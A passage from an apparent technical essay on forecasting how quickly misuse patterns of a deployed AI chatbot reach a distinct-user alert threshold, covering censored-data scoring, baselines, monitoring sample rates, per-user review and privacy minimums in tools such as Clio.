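A company with the previous model's logs can deal with both problems by working user by user. It finds everyone who asked the old model for, say, a fake medical invoice, and estimates the new model's elicitation probability for each request. It then applies the aggregate-risk formula to each user's requests separately to get the chance that the user would have succeeded at least once. The sum of these chances is the expected number of distinct users who would have succeeded over the period the logs cover.

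For example, if 100 requests each have a 2% chance of success, the expected number of successes is two and the aggregate risk is 87%, whoever sent them. The expected number of distinct users who succeed is two if 100 people sent one request each, but 0.87 if one person sent all 100.

This calculation can use existing statistical methods, but it needs account labels that the published studies leave out. Its weakness is that it doesn't account for how people react to the answers they get. Someone who got a fake invoice from the old model on the first attempt left one request in the log. If the new model refuses that request, the same person might try five other wordings, and the calculation would miss those attempts.

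### Using test results as a prior for R

Before launch, the forecaster can make a starting estimate of R from the tests and revise it once real sightings arrive. The value of θ has to come from the previous model's logs, similar patterns or, later, the pilot.

For common behaviour, R is the replay's rate per message times the expected number of messages per day. For rarer patterns, the company can search the old logs for relevant requests instead of sampling at random. If it finds 1,200 requests for fake invoices in 30 days of logs, and the new model would comply with 25% of them on average, R is ten a day. This method avoids the limit of one in 200,000 messages, provided that the search finds most of the relevant requests.

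The forecaster should then calculate how the test's error affects the wait. If errors in R are roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale and the median error is a factor of 1.5, 95% of them will be within a factor of about 3.2. For a given θ, the wait is inversely proportional to R, so with θ at 10 the 147-day wait becomes a range of about 45 to 480 days. With errors as large as those for WildChat, the range is about two weeks to more than four years. These ranges leave out uncertainty in θ, which matters more than the error in R.

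Once the model is in use, real sightings quickly outweigh the tests. A starting estimate with a median error of 1.5 carries about as much information as three independent sightings. If the tests suggest ten sightings a day, the forecaster can act as if monitoring had already recorded three sightings in 0.3 days. After n sightings in t days, the updated estimate is

R = (3 + n)/(0.3 + t).

If the first two days bring four sightings, the updated estimate is about three a day, much closer to the two a day in the data than to the ten a day from the tests. But sightings from the same person are not independent, so if one user produced all four, the forecaster should give the tests more weight. Jones and colleagues' forecasts of how many queries would exceed a given elicitation probability had an average error of about sixfold, and a starting estimate that uncertain carries less weight than one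 sighting.

When a model gains a new ability, the old logs contain few or no relevant requests. Before Grok gained image editing in December 2025, a test could have measured how often it would comply with requests to undress someone in a photograph, but not how many X users would copy the request from one another. The number of people who ask also affects the wait more than how often the model complies does, because extra people raise θ as well as R.

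## Testing a forecast on past patterns and deciding whether to wait

A company that has already run several models can test these methods on misuse patterns from earlier deployments. It can hide everything after the first week, forecast the waiting time T_k from what remains, and compare the forecast with what happened. No company appears to have published such a test. The closest work, by Beraha and colleagues on shopping data, used the same design but left out every case that did not reach its target.

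### Choosing the patterns

Suppose 100 patterns each had two users after a week, and 20 of them had five users by day 90. A forecast of 20% for each pattern would be right. But analysts who choose test cases from memory will mostly remember patterns that spread, perhaps 15 of those 20 and only five of the other 80. In their sample, 75% of patterns reached five users, so the correct forecast looks far too low.

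The company should instead include every pattern that met a rule it could have applied on day 7, such as "at least two confirmed users", whether or not the pattern appeared again. The same bias can return through the definitions, because companies often define a pattern only after it has become common. The company should put patterns it defined after the pilot in a separate group.

The forecaster should see the data as they stood on day 7, without later reviews, appeals or links between accounts. But the true waiting time should come from the corrected records. If any of the model's settings are based on past patterns, those patterns should come from deployments earlier than the ones in the test.

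Few rare patterns will have long records, but a company can make artificial ones. For example, it could randomly divide the 2,000 users of a common pattern into 20 groups of 100. Each group would then resemble a rarer pattern and still include real people's pauses, bans and changes of habit. The groups wouldn't be independent, since one viral post would affect them all. People drawn to common misuse may also behave differently from those drawn to rare misuse.

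### Patterns that never reached the threshold

Many patterns in the test will not reach k while the company is watching. Statisticians call these cases *censored*, because the company knows only that the wait was longer than the time it spent watching.

Dropping censored cases rewards forecasts that are too early. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) shows this with 10,000 simulated product failures. After four months, only 21% of the products had failed. On those products alone, a forecaster with accurate probabilities scored worse on average than one who had the same information but consistently predicted failure too soon (0.315 against 0.237, where lower is better). When the score covered every product over six months, the accurate forecaster did better (0.232 against 0.275).

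The score that gives the right ranking is simple to calculate. On each day up to a fixed horizon τ, such as day 365, the company takes the forecast chance that the count has reached k by then. It subtracts 1 if the count has reached k and 0 if not, squares the result, and adds up the days:

∫₀^τ (F(s) − 1{T_k ≤ s})² ds,

where F(s) is the forecast chance of reaching k by day s. A pattern that hasn't reached k by day 365 counts as 0 throughout, and it makes no difference whether it would have got there on day 400 or never. Taggart and colleagues used this score to compare two Australian flood-forecasting systems, although in more than 81% of forecasts the river stayed below the lowest flood level for the whole seven days.

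Taggart and colleagues also prove that no score limited to a fixed horizon can properly assess forecasts of the average wait. Two forecasts may be identical for the first year and differ only in whether the remaining patterns take two years or twenty. Their average waits are then far apart, but a one-year test can't show which forecast is better.

Follow-up will often vary in length, because a company may retire one model after four months and keep another for a year. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) covers this case. One of its scores is −ln f(t) for a pattern that reached k on day t, where f is the forecast's probability density, and −ln(1 − F(c)) for a pattern whose follow-up ended on day c without reaching k, where F(c) is the forecast's probability of reaching k by day c. If a pattern had not reached 50 users when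 follow-up ended, a forecast that gave a 95% chance of reaching 50 by then gets a penalty of 3.0, one that gave 78% gets 1.5, and one that gave 100% gets an infinite penalty.

Uneven follow-up also biases the answers to questions such as "will it reach k by day 90?" Suppose half of the deployments lasted 60 days and half lasted at least 90. The company knows the answer for a pattern that reached k on day 20 in any deployment, but knows it for a slow pattern only in the longer ones. Fast patterns are therefore overrepresented by two to one, and the company should give each of them half weight.

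These corrections assume that when follow-up ends is unrelated to the length of the wait. That assumption fails if a company tightens its safeguards because a pattern is spreading, since it then cuts off the patterns that were about to reach k. The company should record why each follow-up ended and report such cases separately.

### Baselines and ranges

Any model should be compared with a simpler forecast, such as a straight line. In the main example, the pilot found 21 users in seven days, so extrapolating the average rate puts the fiftieth user on day 17. It is better to extrapolate the rate at the end of the pilot. Dividing the nine singletons by seven days gives an estimate of about 1.3 new users a day, which puts the fiftieth user on day 30. If users act independently at steady rates, new arrivals can only slow down, so day 30 is also an estimate of the earliest date by which the company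 should expect 50 users.

The company's own record may be the hardest baseline for a forecasting model to beat. If 20% of past patterns with about 20 users after a week reached 50 users by day 90, the baseline forecast for every new pattern with about 20 users after a week is a 20% chance of doing the same. A complicated model is worth using only if its forecasts are more accurate than this baseline.

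The company should also check whether its 90% ranges contain the true wait 90% of the time, with about 5% of waits shorter than the range and about 5% longer. It should check the two ends separately because follow-up may end before k distinct users have been seen. For example, if the range runs from day 20 to day 200 and follow-up ended on day 120 without reaching k, the company knows that the wait was not shorter than the range, but not whether it was longer.

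A fuller check uses the whole forecast. *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions* (2018) divides each forecast into ten bands of equal probability, and about a tenth of the events should fall in each. *Toward Conditional Distribution Calibration in Survival Prediction* (2024) describes spreading each censored case evenly over the bands that remain possible. If follow-up ended when the forecast chance of having reached k was 60%, each of the last four bands receives a quarter of a case. But *Countdown Regression* (2018) warns that this makes forecasts look too good when censored cases far outnumber the rest, as they usually will with rare misuse. This happens because the even spreading assumes part of what the check is meant to test.

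Twenty patterns are too few for a convincing result. A company might reject its ranges if they miss the true wait five or more times out of 20, which happens 4% of the time when the ranges are sound. Ranges that contain the true wait 75% of the time would still pass this test 41% of the time. With 100 independent patterns and a limit of 15 misses, these ranges would pass only about 1% of the time.

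If the ranges are too narrow, the company can widen them by the amount that would have worked in the past, then test the wider ranges on a later deployment. Taggart and colleagues used 2023 data to adjust forecasts of strong wind in Sydney, and the average penalty for the 2024 forecast ranges fell from 6.02 hours to 2.66. However, the wind reached the chosen speed on 73% of days in 2023, and they note that rarer events would need more data. In *Dynamic prediction intervals for survival times* (2026), adjusting 90% ranges brought their coverage closer to 90% in several difficult simulations, but coverage stayed too low when there were few cases and heavy censoring.

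### What to report

A forecast should give the chance of reaching k users by each of several dates under each of several models. The next table does this for the main example, which has 21 users on day 7 and a threshold of 50.

| Model | By day 30 | By day 90 | By day 365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 potential misusers | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Logarithmic curve, θ known to be 10 | under 0.1% | 20% | 95% |
| Logarithmic curve, θ estimated from the pilot | about 1% | about 28% | about 78% |
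| Power law, α = 0.42 | about 1% | 97% | over 99% |
| Linear extrapolation | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

Allowing for uncertainty in the spread parameter θ raises the chance of an early date and lowers the chance of reaching 50 users within a year. Under every model except linear extrapolation, reaching 50 users by day 30 is very unlikely. The models' forecasts for day 90 disagree almost completely, so they don't give a company a reliable answer for that date. Reporting a single date, such as "day 147", would hide this disagreement.

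### Signs of a bad forecast

A forecast based on very few singletons is unreliable, because the estimated rate of new users depends on them. With two singletons after a week, the best estimate is one new user every three or four days, but the 95% range is from about one a day to one a month.

First sightings can also come in bursts, for example if nine of the 21 users appeared on one afternoon with the same prompt. The forecaster should repeat the calculation without the burst and report separately how another burst would change the forecast.

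The forecaster should also remove the heaviest user and fit the model again. Suppose one person produced 40 of the 70 sightings in the pilot. Without that person, the estimate of θ rises from 10.2 to about 26, and the company expects to reach 50 users, still counting the person removed, on day 34 instead of day 138. One person's habits are almost no evidence of when new users will appear, so a forecast this sensitive to them is unreliable. A model fitted only to each user's first sighting would avoid this problem, although it would still be uncertain with so few users.

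The company can repeat the forecast every week. If the expected date was day 60 after one week, day 80 after two and day 105 after three, the forecast probably underestimates how quickly discoveries slow down.

### How much misuse happens during the wait

On the logarithmic curve, the number of sightings by the time the expected count reaches k is

θ(e^(k/θ) − 1).

With θ at 10 and k at 50, the formula gives about 1,470 sightings, compared with 50 if no user ever repeated the misuse. The total daily rate R does not appear in the formula, so if every user becomes twice as active, the wait is half as long but the company still records about 1,470 sightings during it.

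Actual misuse may be much higher than this. If monitoring reads a random fraction s of conversations, the formula's result must be divided by s. A company that reads a twentieth of conversations will still have seen about 1,470 offending ones when the expected count reaches 50, but users will have had about 29,000 by then.

The company can ban a pattern's heaviest users while it waits to learn how widespread the pattern is. In the model with θ at 10, about six users each account for more than 5% of sightings and together produce about 60%. Nearly all of them appear within ten days. If the company banned those six on day 10 and the bans held, there would be about 650 sightings by day 147 instead of 1,470. The bans would not delay the fiftieth user, because the count already includes the six.

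### Lowering the threshold

The next table shows the effect of different thresholds in the main example. The last column estimates how many of the 200 patterns listed earlier would reach each threshold among ten million users, which is roughly how many cases analysts would have to examine.

| Threshold | Time until the expected count reaches it | Sightings by then | Sightings while waiting for the last user | Patterns to examine |
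|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 hours | 6 | 2 | 35 |
| 10 | 1.7 days | 17 | 3 | 22 |
| 25 | 11 days | 112 | 12 | 5 |
| 50 | 147 days | 1,470 | 141 | fewer than 1 |

Moving from nine distinct users to ten takes about three more sightings, while moving from 49 to 50 takes about 141. Five unconnected users are already good evidence that people discover a misuse independently, and the fiftieth adds little. If the threshold is meant to provide that evidence, 50 is hard to justify for misuse that does real harm.

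A low threshold mainly creates more work, but it also leads to more mistakes. Reviewers' errors alone can eventually bring the count to five, so analysts would need to check the five users again before acting. Acting too soon can also harm other customers, because a filter tightened in response to five fake medical invoices may start refusing people who want an honest invoice template.

### Reading more, and choosing whose conversations to read

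Reading more conversations shortens the wait without changing the threshold. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that Anthropic's analysis tool Clio cost $48.81 per 100,000 conversations at 2024 prices, almost all of it for summarising them. With 100 million conversations a day, reading a twentieth of them would cost about $2,400 a day and reading all of them about $49,000. In the main example, reading all of them instead of a twentieth would cut the wait from eight years to 147 days. Using a cheap classifier to pass only suspicious conversations to a more expensive model could cost much less, but the classifier would miss additional cases.

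A company with a fixed budget may also shorten the wait by reading fewer conversations from its heavy customers. Suppose one million heavy customers produce 50 million conversations a day, 30 million light customers produce another 50 million, and the company can read half of the total. If it samples at random, it reads half of each group's conversations. If it instead reads at most five a day from each heavy customer, it can read 90% of the light customers' conversations. If the misusers it hasn't yet seen are mostly light customers, this reduces the wait in the main example from 295 days to about 164.

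The cap makes monitoring more likely to miss a heavy customer who offends only once, so the company should vary the limit or raise it for accounts already under suspicion. It also has to record how much it read from each user, because exposure now differs between users. Unlike sampling by user in this way, permanently ignoring half of all users would make the wait much longer.

### Reviewing one user at a time

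For severe harms the threshold should be one user, and OpenAI already reviews accounts flagged for violence this way. Cases with signs of serious real-world harm get a deeper investigation using structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts advise on difficult ones. The company says it notifies the police when there is an imminent and credible risk to others.

Anthropic's safety teams don't wait for several users either. The next table sets out how Tamkin and colleagues distinguish the two uses of Clio.

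| | Research use | Safety use |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum numbers of accounts and conversations | Yes | No |
| Model check that removes private descriptions | Yes | No |
| Results link back to accounts | No | Yes |
| Access to results | Summaries available more widely | A small number of authorised staff |
| Traffic | Free and Pro conversations on Claude.ai | Also some traffic through Anthropic's programming interface |

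When a safety run shows a suspicious cluster, designated staff can read the flagged conversations in a secure environment. Anthropic says it does not act automatically on clusters alone. It also narrows the data before clustering. Before the 2024 US elections, Claude selected conversations about American politics and voting, and Clio grouped only those. This makes a rare kind of misuse more likely to form its own cluster instead of being grouped into a broader one.

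Clio can still miss a single dangerous conversation, so the company also needs a classifier for specific severe harms and a person to review each flagged user.

### The case for high minimums

Removing the minimums everywhere would be a mistake. Tamkin and colleagues count information as private if it could identify a small organisation, such as a business of 15 people. Five accounts could all belong to that business, so a minimum of five would not protect it. In their test of Clio, about 10% of raw conversations contained private information, compared with about 1.5% of summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions. The minimums are one of four safeguards behind that result, and they acknowledge that several safeguards could fail together.

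They also worry that people may see such a system as invasive and lose trust in AI assistants. People ask chatbots about illness, debt and divorce, and some would stop if they thought an unusual question would bring their conversations to an employee's attention. Reviewing every flagged user makes this worse. If a classifier raised ten false alarms a day, staff would read the conversations of about 3,650 innocent people a year. That may be acceptable for detecting a pattern that could kill people, but it is hard to justify for catching fake invoices sooner.

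These reasons justify limiting who sees a description of a pattern, but they don't require the company to delay its own alarm. It can keep a high minimum for anything researchers or the public will see, and use a separate count to alert a few authorised staff at five confirmed users. Counts are also easier to protect than descriptions. Tamkin and colleagues say that formal guarantees such as *differential privacy* are hard to apply to Clio's detailed text, and *Urania* (2025), which explores how to provide such guarantees, describes Clio's protections as heuristic. Differential privacy ensures that adding or removing any one person barely changes the chance of each possible output. A standard way to provide it for a single count is to add random noise. At a common setting, the noisy count is within three of the true number 95% of the time. Publishing a new count every day would require more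 noise for the same protection.

A separate alarm works only for patterns the company has already defined. The company still has to find new kinds of misuse through clusters, and for those it must choose between restricted safety runs and a longer wait.

The forecast can be enough to decide whether to wait, even when it can't give a reliable date. In the main example, the power law is the most optimistic of the realistic models, and its expected count reaches 50 on day 56, after about 560 sightings. If the company would not accept 560 fake medical invoices, it can decide not to wait without knowing which model is right.
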